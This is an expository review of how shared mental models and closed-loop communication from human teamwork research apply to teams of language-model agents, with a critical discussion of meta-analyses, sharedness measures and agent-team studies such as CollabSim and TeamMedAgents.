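# Shared mental models and closed-loop communication in teams of language-model agents

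## Teamwork research and teams of language-model agents

Shared mental models and closed-loop communication are ideas from the study of human teams. A shared mental model is overlapping knowledge of the task and the team that lets members predict what the others will do and adjust their own work to fit. In closed-loop communication, the sender gives a message, the receiver states what they understood, and the sender confirms or corrects it. Both ideas developed around people who work under pressure, such as aircrews, soldiers and medical staff. Software developers now apply them to teams of language models.

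### What an agent team is

A language model on its own produces text and keeps no memory between runs. A builder turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that lets it act. Before each run, the program assembles the agent's context, which is the model's entire input: its instructions, the messages it has received, and the results of its earlier actions. If the model writes a command, such as a search or a file edit, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. If the model writes a message to another agent, the program copies it into that agent's context. The cycle then repeats.

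An agent team is two or more such instances, each with its own context, that exchange messages and work on one task. Often they are copies of one model and differ only in their contexts. Each instance gets its role from its instructions. A typical team has a planner that splits the task into parts, workers that carry them out, and a reviewer that checks the results. Builders keep the contexts separate because a context has a maximum length, several workers can run at once, and a reviewer that has not seen a worker's reasoning is less likely to repeat its mistakes.

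When agents have separate contexts, what one agent learns stays in its own context until that agent shares it in a message. Suppose a planner tells a worker to add an export function to an accounting program, and tells a reviewer to check that exported dates put the month first. Halfway through, the worker discovers that the files go to a European tax office, puts the day first, and reports that the export function is finished. The report is true but doesn't mention the new date order. The reviewer's context still holds the old requirement, so it rejects correct work, even though neither agent reasoned badly from the information it had.

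Human teams have the same problem. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) studied twenty pairs of people who had to find and photograph objects in a video game. The spotter had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the photographer had strong binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to share information over an audio channel. Across four eight-minute levels, the researchers identified 1,447 discrepancies between the partners' beliefs. These were contradictions between partners, false beliefs, unsupported beliefs, and omissions, where one partner lacked information the other had. Omissions were by far the most common, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. The counts need some caution because a language model detected the discrepancies and the researchers inferred omissions partly from what each person's role implied they should know. Still,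 the typical failure was that information never reached the other partner, as also happened with the export function.

### The shared mental model and the "Big Five"

Around 1990, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists who worked with military teams, noticed that expert crews could often coordinate without needing to talk. They explained this by proposing that the members had a shared mental model, meaning compatible understandings of the situation that let each member work out what the others would need next. They set out the theory with Sharolyn Converse in 1993. The original theory divided this shared knowledge into four parts: the equipment, the task, the members of the team, and how they interact.

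Later researchers mostly combined the four into two. The task part covers goals, procedures, tools, constraints and what is likely to happen. The team part covers who has which role, what each member is good at, and how work and information pass between them. In the accounting example, the task part includes the date format. The team part includes the fact that the reviewer checks against the planner's specification and needs to hear of any change to it. A worker could have the task part exactly right and still cause the failure because it lacked the team part.

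The best-known attempt to place this idea in a full account of teamwork is by Salas, Sims and Burke (2005), in *Is there a “Big Five” in Teamwork?*, who reviewed twenty years of literature, found more than 138 models of team effectiveness, and boiled them down to five components:

- team leadership, which means directing and coordinating the others' work;
- mutual performance monitoring, or keeping track of how teammates are doing and catching their slips;
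- backup behaviour, which is stepping in when a teammate has too much to do;
- adaptability, the capacity to change the plan when conditions change;
- team orientation, the disposition to weigh others' input and put the team's goals above one's own.

For these to work together, they argued, a team also needs three coordinating mechanisms: shared mental models, closed-loop communication and mutual trust. For example, a nurse can take over part of a colleague's work only if she knows what that work is and can tell that the colleague is falling behind. The mechanisms also depend on one another. Communication keeps the shared model up to date as the situation changes, and the shared model helps the team coordinate under stress, when people talk less. The framework synthesizes earlier research and offers propositions for others to test, so its popularity should not count as evidence that the parts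 are related in the way the diagram shows.

Salas and colleagues wanted team members' mental models to be "sufficiently similar and compatible" to steer everyone toward the same objectives, but not identical. Engineers who borrow from the paper tend to leave out this point. Identical models would take too long to build, if people could build them at all, and the team would lose the different perspectives that lead to alternative solutions. A surgeon and an anaesthetist, for example, need to agree about the patient and the order of events, but neither needs the other's training.

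### Closing the loop, and grounding

Closed-loop communication came into medicine from military and aviation practice. In a resuscitation, the team leader might say, "Anna, one milligram of adrenaline, intravenous." Anna answers, "One milligram of adrenaline, intravenous," and the leader says, "Correct." If Anna had misheard and answered "ten milligrams", the leader could have stopped her before she gave the drug. Naming Anna also helps. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a randomised pilot study in veterinary training, includes a named receiver in its definition of the first step, because when an order is called out to a whole room, everyone may assume that someone else is handling it.

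Definitions of closed-loop communication differ over the second step. Salas and colleagues say that the receiver interprets the message and acknowledges its receipt. *Primary teamwork competencies*, a list from a US health agency, likewise requires only "receipt and acknowledgement", so a bare "got it" would satisfy both definitions. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, an observational study of trauma teams, defines the step more strictly, as a "check-back" confirming that the receiver took in the information correctly. The difference matters because the sender can compare a read-back, in which the receiver restates the content, with the original message, but "got it" gives them nothing to compare.

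In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan proposed a more general theory that explains why people need these practices. They described conversation as joint work, which they called grounding. On their account, a speaker adds something to a conversation only when the listener has given enough evidence for both to accept that it was understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Light evidence is usually enough, such as a nod, an "mm-hm", or a next remark that makes sense. Stronger evidence takes more effort, and people try to keep their joint effort down, so they save it for occasions that call for it, such as repeating the digits when taking down a telephone number. Closed-loop communication is grounding with a high standard of evidence set in advance, for situations in which a misunderstanding could kill someone and nobody has time to judge how much checking each remark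 needs.

Language models seem to be weak at everyday grounding, which means establishing common ground through acts such as clarifications and acknowledgements. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on people who work alongside agents, cites a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues across several sets of dialogues. When models wrote the next turn of a conversation, they produced fewer of these acts than people did and appeared to assume common ground instead of establishing it.

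### What the human studies found

In a classic study of shared mental models, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately filled in grids comparing concepts two at a time, and a network-based algorithm calculated how closely the partners' answers matched. Greater similarity in how partners understood the task was associated with better teamwork and performance later, as was greater similarity in how they understood the team. In this study, how the partners worked together fully accounted for the link between similar mental models and team effectiveness.

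Fifty-six pairs of students are weak evidence for a theory, so the pooled results carry more weight. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, combined 65 studies covering 3,738 groups and about 18,000 people. They studied "team cognition", which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, in which each member knows different things and everyone knows who knows what. After a correction for measurement error, team cognition correlated with team performance at .38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This means that about 14 per cent (.38 squared) of the differences in performance goes with differences in team cognition, a respectable share in psychology, though most of the variation remains unexplained. Team cognition still accounted for nearly 7 per cent of the differences in performance after DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus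 allowed for how cohesive the teams were and how well they carried out their teamwork.

*The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) repeated the analysis seven years later on a database of 128 studies. The overall figure barely changed, but the order of the two kinds of team knowledge reversed.

| Correlation with team performance | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues |
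|---|---|---|
| All team cognition | .38 | .35 |
| Shared mental models | .32 | .39 |
| Knowing who knows what | .44 | .29 |

The second analysis includes the studies from the first, so the newer results must have been quite strongly in the opposite direction. The sensible reading is that both kinds of knowledge correlate with better performance, at around .3 to .4, and that no design should depend on one being stronger than the other. This matters for agent teams because a builder can either give every agent all the information or give each agent a directory of which agent holds what.

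In the 2010 analysis, the correlation with performance was .44 when raters or the team itself judged performance, but .31 with objective measures such as simulation scores. Part of the gap may arise because raters reward teams that look well coordinated. The shared-model figure also combines similarity (how closely members' models matched each other) with accuracy (how closely they matched an expert's), although members can share a model that is wrong. Taken separately, similarity correlated with performance at .30 and accuracy at .34, a difference too small to rank them.

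The link between shared knowledge and performance also varies with the type of team. *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) covers 107 studies and 7,778 teams and reports the same overall correlation of .35. The correlation was .28 in teams with a clear central leader and .35 in teams without one. It was .22 in teams whose members mostly worked at different times and .36 in those whose members worked at the same time. Among teams that sat together, it was .23 for those that communicated through computers and .35 for those that did not. Agent teams commonly have a central planner, exchange only text, and often work asynchronously, so they most resemble the human teams in which shared knowledge was less closely related to performance. This comparison is suggestive at best. Only six studies covered teams working at different times and ten covered teams communicating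 through computers, and several of these characteristics tended to occur together, so it is hard to tell which was responsible.

There are also null results. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared the mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with archived safety and efficiency records for 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of model they measured had a significant linear relation with either outcome, but the two interacted, so the importance of sharing one depended on the other. The simple version of the theory did not hold in one of the field's most realistic settings, with working professionals and outcomes that matter outside the laboratory.

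Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Researchers typically measured how similar the members' mental models were and checked whether teams with more similar models did better. The correlation may arise because skilled people both understand the task alike and perform well. Influence can also run backwards, since working together smoothly is one way people come to see things alike, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe the relation between team cognition and teamwork as reciprocal. They found almost no difference between experiments and other studies (.35 against .36 for team cognition as a whole). That is some reassurance, though a study can count as an experiment because researchers varied something other than how much the members shared. The interventions that Salas and colleagues cite come closer to a causal test. Fuller briefings from a leader made members' models more similar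 and more accurate, and teams trained in communication tended to do better than teams without that training. However, the briefing result concerns how to create a shared model and doesn't show how that model affects performance, while the training result concerns communication in general.

Evidence on closed-loop communication comes mainly from medicine. In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017) examined the orders that doctors gave while treating injured children. Almost all the orders were audible, about a third were directed to a particular person, and only 101, or 26 per cent, had a closed loop. Orders took 3.85 minutes to complete on average. At any given moment, an outstanding order with a closed loop was 3.6 times as likely to be completed as one without (hazard ratio, 95 per cent confidence interval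 2.5 to 5.3). El-Shafy and colleagues describe this as completion 3.6 times sooner, which is not strictly what a hazard ratio measures.

That is a large effect for a few extra words. But nobody assigned orders to be open or closed. Staff may have closed the loop more often on orders they could carry out at once, or when they were free both to answer and to act. The study also measured speed, whereas the usual argument for closed-loop communication is that it prevents errors. The study therefore supports the view that closed loops are associated with resuscitations that go well, but finding out how much they contribute would take a randomized trial.

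### Why the human results may not carry over

Even if every one of these correlations reflected a cause, agents differ from people in ways that touch both mechanisms directly.

People develop a shared model slowly, through training, briefings and working together, and the studies measured the model they had formed by the end. With agents, a program can put the same description of the task, the roles and the plan in every context before work begins. Such a description is a shared situational record. Salas and colleagues discuss a similar approach in human teams, from 1950s research that put control panels where everyone could see them, so that members did not have to rely on colleagues for information. They judged this useful where feasible, but often there is too much information for everyone to have all of it. Agents can each be given far more, but having the same text in view does not ensure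 that they act on it compatibly, which is the central point Lindley and colleagues make. A plan can stay in a repository long after the work has moved on, and an agent that retrieves it cannot tell from the plan alone that it is out of date. They also cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files, written to give agents background on their work, raised the cost of running them and did not generally improve their success. Measuring how much agents share is therefore harder than it looks, because they can so easily be given identical text.

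Agents can also repeat a message word for word without effort. When Anna repeats "one milligram of adrenaline", she shows that she heard the order, was paying attention and can hold it in mind, all of which can fail in a noisy room. Between agents, the words nearly always arrive intact because a program copies them, and a model can reproduce a sentence from its context whatever it does next. Repetition is worst at catching the failures that remain, in which the receiver interprets the instruction differently from how the sender meant it or later acts as if it had never arrived. A read-back in the receiver's own words should do better, but its limits also need testing on agents.

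In human studies, teams differ in how alike their members think, and those differences predict performance. Copies of one model already share most of their general knowledge and their ways of reading an instruction, so a high similarity score may reflect their common origin more than anything they worked out about the task. The human evidence is little help in judging how this similarity affects performance. Niler and colleagues found a stronger link between team cognition and performance in teams of mixed social background (.42) than in uniform ones (.32), but these figures rest on eight and twelve studies, and they found no reliable difference between teams with similar and with varied expertise. Even two people with the same training and background are far less alike than two instances of one model. Such close similarity can help, since copies will often fill a gap in an instruction in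 the same way without discussing it. It also makes a second reader less likely to catch a mistake. If a planner writes "next Friday" and means the 12th, but the model habitually reads the phrase as the 5th, the worker and the reviewer are both likely to choose the 5th, and neither will notice the error.

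## What it means for agents to share a model, and how sharing is measured

Whether a worker and a reviewer that misread "next Friday" in the same way share a model of the deadline depends on what "share" means. People who build and study agent teams use the word for at least five conditions:

1. The same text is in every agent's context.
2. The agents give matching answers to questions about the task or the team.
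3. Their answers match and are also correct.
4. Each agent correctly expects what its teammates know and will do.
5. The agents have common knowledge of the facts that matter: everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end.

The later conditions are mostly harder to arrange, but a team can meet one without meeting all the earlier ones. For example, two agents can give the same answers after reading different documents, and an agent can predict a teammate perfectly while disagreeing with it. Here, "know" and "expect" mean only that an agent's answers and actions fit the facts.

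### Meeting one condition and failing the next

Suppose two agents look after an online shop. One, the mover, will copy the customer database to a new server. The other, the tester, runs tests that write fake orders into the database. The tests have to stop before the move, or the fake orders will be copied too. The shop's owner puts one line into both agents' contexts: "The database moves on Friday at 6."

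Both agents now have the same text, but the tester's context also contains a list of evening maintenance jobs. The tester therefore reads "6" as 6 p.m., while the mover reads it as 6 a.m. They give different answers when asked what time the move starts.

If both had settled on the evening, their answers would match but be wrong, because the owner meant the morning, before the shop opens. Comparing the two answers would not reveal the mistake.

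Suppose the owner corrects the line to "6 a.m.", so that both agents have the right time for the move. The mover expects the tester to stop by itself shortly before 6, but the tester has instructions to keep going until it gets a message, and the mover sends none. The tests run through the move even though the two agents agree on every fact about the database.

Suppose they sort that out, and the tester will stop by itself five minutes before the move. The owner then postpones the move to 7 in a log that records who has opened it. Each agent reads the note, checks the record and sees that the other has read it too. Both now correctly expect the tester to stop at 6:55 and the mover to start at 7. But neither knows that the other checked the record, so they lack common knowledge of the new time. As far as the mover knows, the tester may think the mover missed the note, and may stop at 5:55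 to be safe. This causes no problem here, but common knowledge matters when an agent will act only if it is certain that the other will too. Agents cannot establish it through messages that may get lost, however many they exchange.

### A definition from earlier agent research

Researchers studied shared models for software agents well before language-model agents existed. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*, proposed a formal definition based on a list of questions the model has to answer. Agents share a model *M* to extent θ, a number between 0 and 1, when each agent's own model answers every question on the list (complete subject overlap with *M*) and its agreement with *M* is at least θ. For example, if θ is 0.8 and there are ten questions, at least eight of each agent's answers must match those in *M*.

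How fully agents share a model depends on which questions are on the list. If the list covers only when the database moves and to which server, the mover and the tester can share their model completely while each waits for the other to deal with the tests. Their models no longer match completely once the list includes who ends the tests and on what signal. The definition also doesn't require a shared model to be correct. Agreement with *M* measures correctness if *M* correctly describes the task, but *M* can also be a mistake that everyone makes.

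*Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2011) extended the definition to models made of parts. Each part is weighted by how much it matters to the team in its present circumstances, and the sharedness of the whole model is the weighted sum of the sharedness of its parts. Some parts are models of teammates, and these nest. For example, an agent called Arnie has a model of the team that contains a model of his teammate Bernie, which contains what Arnie thinks Bernie believes about the team. Correct expectations require a layer or two of this nesting, not the infinite number that common knowledge would require.

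They tried the idea in a small pilot with four teams of three programmed agents, which had to fetch six coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each agent could see only the blocks in its own room and could not see its teammates. One team did not communicate, one exchanged facts about the blocks, one exchanged intentions, and one exchanged both. The team that exchanged both was clearly the fastest. Exchanging only one kind of information helped a little when colours recurred in the order, and not at all when all six colours were different. This makes sense, because agents that know where every block is can still go for the same one, and the second trip is wasted if that colour is needed only once. Four teams are too few to settle anything about the weights, but the pilot illustrates why a single figure for sharedness can mislead.

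As in human teams, members need not share everything. Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk argued in *Context-Sensitive Sharedness Criteria for Teamwork* (2014) that designers should specify how much knowledge a team shares, which knowledge, and among whom. In one of their examples, all members share their intentions to at least 90 per cent, while only the two leaders need to know what the others are capable of. They list accuracy as a separate criterion and warn that too much similarity can lead to groupthink.

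### Systems in which sharing was simpler

The clearest demonstration that sharing helps artificial agents comes from robots that ran on rules and stored facts. In *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, 2020), people in a virtual spacecraft marked landmarks on a map while two robots repaired damaged tubes in three wings of the ship. For half the participants, the robots shared one store of facts, while for the other half, each robot had its own and learned about the other only if the person passed the information on. The robots followed the same rules in both conditions.

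Teams whose robots shared a store averaged 9.51 on a score that multiplied session length by map accuracy, while the other teams averaged 5.60. They repaired 54 per cent of the damaged tubes instead of 35 per cent, largely because the robots no longer ended up in the same wing or travelled to one that the other had just finished. The size of the difference is less certain than it looks, because the analysis covers 26 of 36 participants and the researchers excluded eight of the missing ten for very short sessions or a zero on the map, both of which affect the score. The reason for the difference is still fairly clear from how the robots behaved.

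That system met the first two conditions together, because both robots read the store's records with the same rule. When the store recorded that Robot Two was in wing Beta, both drew the same conclusion. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg, 2021) used a similar shortcut. Its planning program treated a message as an action whose effect is that the receivers believe its content. The simulated rescue agents kept track of one another's beliefs and sent a message only when they saw something that conflicted with those beliefs and would help a teammate. This selective strategy did better than the baselines in every scenario tested.

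If a program stores every message it receives, its builder can safely assume that it holds the information it was sent. A message to a language model only adds text to the model's context, so the builder has to measure whether the text changes the model's answers and whether those answers are right.

### Structured reports compared by program

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, pooled 23 studies of human teams and found that the relationships between shared models and other team variables varied with how researchers measured the models.

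For agents, the simplest instrument is the state assertion, a report of the task state in fixed fields. Every agent fills in the same form, with fields such as the time of the move or whether a backup exists, and a program compares the entries. Take two agents that each report ten fields, with four possible values per field. They agree on eight fields, and on five they are both right. Three different figures describe this result:

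| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
| Chance-corrected agreement | (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) | 0.73 |
| Correct agreement | 5 ÷ 10 | 0.50 |

The correction accounts for matches that happen by chance. Two agents that picked among four values at random would match a quarter of the time, so the corrected agreement is the 0.55 by which these agents exceeded chance, divided by the 0.75 by which they could have exceeded it. Chance agreement is 0.25 only if all four values are equally common. If each agent writes "not started" in 70 per cent of fields and each of the other three values in 10 per cent, chance agreement rises to 0.52 and the corrected agreement drops to 0.58.

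Even an agreement score corrected for chance can be misleadingly high for copies of one model, because the correction assumes that the agents guess independently. To measure what communication contributed, a builder can have the agents fill in the form before they exchange any messages. If they match on seven fields before the conversation and eight afterward, communication added one match.

The agents have the same wrong value on three fields, and at least one of them is wrong on each of the two disputed fields. Comparing their reports therefore exposes only two of the five fields that contain an error, and finding the other three requires an independent record of the facts. The formal definition from Jonker and colleagues can make this team look even better. A model that takes one disputed entry from each agent matches each of them on nine of the ten fields, so the agents share it to extent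 0.9, although neither agent can be right on more than seven.

State assertions are exact and take little effort to collect, and a program can compare them after every step. It can measure, for instance, how far a planner's understanding of the task has diverged from that of the agent carrying it out. But state assertions cover only what the designer thought to include, and most forms describe the task rather than what teammates are expected to do. To test the mover's expectations, its form would need a field for what the tester will do at 5:55, and the program would have to compare that entry with what the tester then did.

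### Questions put to agents during a task

Open questions can reach things for which nobody made a field. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, built a simulator that interviews agents as they work, and ran it on four tasks that researchers had designed for people:

- Shape Factory, in which agents trade shapes to fill their orders;
- DayTrader, in which they choose between a private investment and a group investment with higher total returns that everyone divides equally;
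- Hidden Profile, in which three agents choose a candidate and each has facts that the others lack;
- the Map Task, in which a guide describes a route and a follower draws it on a map that shows only the landmarks.

After every action, a probing module asked each agent about the state of the task, what its partners were trying to do, and what it planned to do itself. From the replies, Chen and colleagues measured how confident each agent said it was that the team shared an understanding, and how similar the agents' replies were. For similarity, a program converted each reply into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

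| Similarity of agents' answers about | Shape Factory | DayTrader | Hidden Profile | Map Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the state of the task | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.840 |
| what the partner is trying to do | 0.855 | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| the agent's own plan | 0.868 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.764 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents have most trouble aligning on their partners' intentions, which score lowest in three of the four tasks. Part of that pattern may come from the measure, which appears to compare agents' answers to the same question. If asked what its partner is trying to do, a guide should say that the follower is drawing a route, and a follower should say that the guide is describing one. These answers differ even though both are correct. The agents' own plans should also differ, and these score lowest of all in the Map Task, where the two roles are least alike. A proper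 test of expectations would compare the guide's account of the follower's aims with the follower's own stated plan. The simulator logs both answers, so this comparison is still possible.

High similarity is also hard to interpret. "I will put my money in the group pot" and "I will keep my money out of the group pot" share most of their words and can score as similar, though they describe opposite plans. A high score also doesn't show that the statements are accurate, because the calculation doesn't compare them with the facts.

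The agents' confidence ratings had little to do with their success. In the standard Hidden Profile task, GPT-5.5 agents all voted for the right candidate and Llama-4 agents never did, yet both groups reported confidence of about 0.93. In the standard Map Task, Llama-4 pairs with ordinary instructions rated their confidence at 0.95 but scored 0.05 for route accuracy. When the guide could watch the follower draw, the accuracy of GPT-5.5 pairs rose from 0.52 to 0.98, while their confidence went from 0.93 to 0.94. The individual results probably rest on very few sessions, because every voting score in Hidden Profile is a multiple of one third, as it would be after a single vote by three agents. Rankings of the models are therefore uncertain, but the general finding is less affected because it recurs across tasks and models.

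In DayTrader, the agents' answers became more alike as groups grew, apparently because, according to the logs, agents converged on private investment so that others could not exploit them. In one failed run, an agent noted that the others had confirmed they were doing the same. By any of the first four conditions, these agents shared a model rather well, but agents can understand one another and still choose not to cooperate, and the group did worse as a result.

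Chen and colleagues also tested whether including theory in the instructions helps. They gave half the agents guidance, based on shared mental models and grounding, to keep track of teammates and maintain a common understanding. In the standard version of DayTrader, the guidance raised cooperation for all four models, from 0 to 83 per cent for Claude 4.6 but only from 3.5 to 3.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. In Hidden Profile with messages limited to 15 words, two models went from a perfect vote without the guidance to no correct votes with it. In the logs, agents sometimes treated the advice as a reason to be polite and settled on an early consensus instead of drawing out what the others knew.

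A model generates its answer to a probe on request, so the answer may not reflect what led to the agent's last action. The question may also change later behaviour if the exchange stays in the agent's context. CollabSim partly compensates for this by recording actions alongside answers, which revealed the gap between confidence and performance.

### Beliefs inferred from dialogue, and models as judges

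Researchers can also infer what each member of a team believes from its conversation, without intervening. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025), in *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, tested how well language models do this for human pairs. In each of six recorded dialogues, a searcher moved through a building while a director elsewhere followed an incomplete map. Three models, and two people working together, read the transcripts and recorded both speakers' beliefs, goals and commitments after each of the 1,142 utterances. These records are called mental-model traces. Two people who also had video of the search produced the reference traces.

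A language model then acted as judge. It compared each trace with the reference and sorted the discrepancies into the same four types that the researchers used for the spotters and photographers. Added up over the six dialogues, the counts are:

| Discrepancies with the reference | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemma | People without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 181 | 931 | 813 | 958 |
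| Omissions | 394 | 930 | 1 | 383 |
| Unsupported beliefs | 645 | 1,510 | 446 | 233 |
| False beliefs | 18 | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 1,238 | 3,396 | 1,265 | 1,577 |

The models typically erred by adding beliefs for which there was no evidence. People did this least but produced the most contradictions, so some of the difficulty comes from following a search by sound alone. The models' mistakes clustered around spatial descriptions and the hesitations of ordinary speech. Agents that exchange tidy text would avoid the problem of hesitations, but not that of spatial descriptions.

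The totals make o3-mini and Gemma look better than people, but they depend on the judge. Each model judged its own traces, and Claude judged the human ones. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz checked the judges' work by hand on the first dialogue:

| Trace, first dialogue | Discrepancies flagged | Correctly flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 177 | 155 | 88% |
| Gemma | 186 | 147 | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 528 | 383 | 73% |
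| People without video | 187 | 98 | 52% |

People, Gemma and o3-mini have almost the same number of discrepancies before the check, but people have by far the fewest after it. The check covered only what the judges had flagged, so it cannot show how many discrepancies the judges missed.

Builders use model judges for most comparisons that a program cannot make, such as whether two agents in a negotiation have really reached a deal. A judge can recognise that "six in the morning" and "06:00" mean the same thing. But in that study, Claude was correct on 73 per cent of the discrepancies it flagged in its own traces and only 52 per cent of those it flagged in the human traces, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of text does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. People therefore need to label a sample from every condition in an experiment, including cases where the judge found nothing wrong.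 A judge built on the same model as the agents may also share their misreadings.

It is not yet known whether discrepancy counts predict how well a team will perform. In the study of spotters and photographers, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used the average count from the first three levels to predict the count on the fourth, and the predictions correlated with the actual counts at 0.56. They caution that this may only mean that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others. They compared counts with performance for only two of the twenty teams, which scored 8 and 5 points out of 19.

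Traces are useful for finding omissions, which questions and forms can miss because nobody thinks to ask about them. But an observer has to guess at anything the speakers leave unsaid. With agent teams, unlike human teams, a researcher can read each agent's whole context and see whether a piece of information ever reached it, though not how the agent interpreted it.

### The Alignment Factor in Communication to Completion

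Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, used a judge's assessments of messages to keep a running score for understanding. Their system simulates a software office in which a manager divides up a task and workers carry it out. In each 15-minute step, an agent works, sends a message, replies or attends a meeting. A chat message takes about three minutes, an email nine or more and a meeting thirty.

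Each worker has an Alignment Factor for its task, which Lu and colleagues offer as a stand-in for a shared mental model. It starts at 0.3. When the worker receives a useful message, the simulator raises the factor by up to 0.5, to a maximum of 1. The factor then determines how fast the worker gets on:

progress = hours worked × Alignment Factor

A worker with a factor of 0.3 completes 0.3 hours' worth of the task in an hour, and one with a factor of 0.6 completes twice as much. The main results come from agents running on GPT-4o and are averages of five runs on one representative task of each size. All the policies finished every task, except that free communication finished 96 per cent of the simple ones.

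| Task | Measure | No communication | Fixed schedule | Free communication | Cost-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (8 hours) | Completion time (hours) | 7.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.50 |
| | Time spent communicating (hours) | – | 2.03 | 3.20 | 1.94 |
| | Alignment Factor | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| | Efficiency | 1.14 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Medium (24 hours) | Completion time (hours) | 20.0 | 14.75 | 14.5 | 13.00 |
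| | Time spent communicating (hours) | – | 2.75 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| | Alignment Factor | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| | Efficiency | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| Complex (40 hours) | Completion time (hours) | 33.5 | 36.25 | 28.0 | 24.75 |
| | Time spent communicating (hours) | – | 8.12 | 14.55 | 7.02 |
| | Alignment Factor | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| | Efficiency | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1.62 |

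The times in the no-communication column follow almost entirely from the starting value. Four workers, each with a factor of 0.3, complete 1.2 hours' worth of work per hour, so a 24-hour task takes them 24 ÷ 1.2 = 20 hours, which matches the table. The same calculation gives 6.7 hours for the simple task and 33.3 for the complex one, against 7 and 33.5 in the table. If Lu and colleagues had chosen a starting value of 0.6, teams that don't communicate would have finished in half the time, even though their understanding would have been no better.

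The simulator makes shared understanding speed up work, so the experiment cannot show that it does. A language model updates the factor by reading the task description and the message and estimating how much the message should help. The factor therefore does not record what a worker understood, and a worker that ignored the message would still speed up. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a high factor does not guarantee working code.

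The experiment does offer some evidence about when to communicate. On the complex task, agents that could talk freely reached a higher factor than the cost-aware agents, 0.65 against 0.55, but spent twice as long communicating and finished more than three hours later. Communicating on a rigid schedule was worse than not communicating at all on that task, but it was the best policy on the simple one. In the table, the cost-aware policy is 9 to 13 per cent more efficient than free communication, well short of the "over 40%" in the abstract. With three newer models on the medium task, its advantage ranged from 7 to 22 per cent. All these figures depend on the simulator's message costs and on the judge's estimates of the messages' value, which were 0.27 for a meeting, 0.15 for a request for help and zero for a progress report. The simulator could test whether understanding helps if tasks ended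 when they passed tests and the factor did not affect how fast agents worked.

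## Shared models and confirmation tested as separate components in medical question answering

In the simulated office, understanding sped up work because the simulator's formula specified that it would. Examination questions avoid this problem because the answer key doesn't depend on how the agents communicate. *TeamMedAgents* (Mishra, Arvan and Zalake, 2026) used medical questions to test parts of the Salas teamwork model one at a time. Its first version, from August 2025, tested the shared mental model and closed-loop communication separately.

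### How the two components work

A team consists of two to four instances of one model, each told to act as a different specialist. They answer a multiple-choice question separately, discuss it, and choose the final answer by weighted vote. The 2025 version has six components that can be switched on separately: leadership, mutual monitoring, team orientation, mutual trust, the shared mental model and closed-loop communication. These are all the components of the Salas model except backup behaviour and adaptability.

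The shared mental model is a shared situational record, a block of text that the program inserts into every agent's prompt. The April 2026 revision includes the template, which has three fields: an analysis of the question, including any trick in the wording; a list of "verified" medical facts; and a list of points still in dispute.

The template defines "verified" facts as those on which the agents agreed after answering separately, but nobody checks them against a textbook. If three copies of a model make the same error about a drug, the program can record it in the block as a verified fact, which every agent then reads. The component therefore promotes similarity between the agents' mental models, while their accuracy still depends on the language model. Mishra and colleagues describe both a task model and a team model in the method section, but the printed template has no field for the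 team model. It does have a field for disputed points, but these come from mutual monitoring, so the field presumably stays empty when the shared model runs alone.

In the closed-loop component, the receiver acknowledges a message and the sender then verifies that it was understood. These steps add no information about the case, so they can help only if one agent would otherwise have missed or misread what another wrote.

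### Results with GPT-4o

For the 2025 results, Mishra and colleagues ran each configuration three times on 50 questions from each of eight medical benchmarks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the main comparison, teams with the shared mental model scored 84.0 per cent on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard ten-option questions, and teams with the closed loop scored 80.0, against 75.3 for one agent. On MedQA, which imitates the US medical licensing exam, the closed loop scored higher than the shared mental model, at 89.0 per cent against 86.3.

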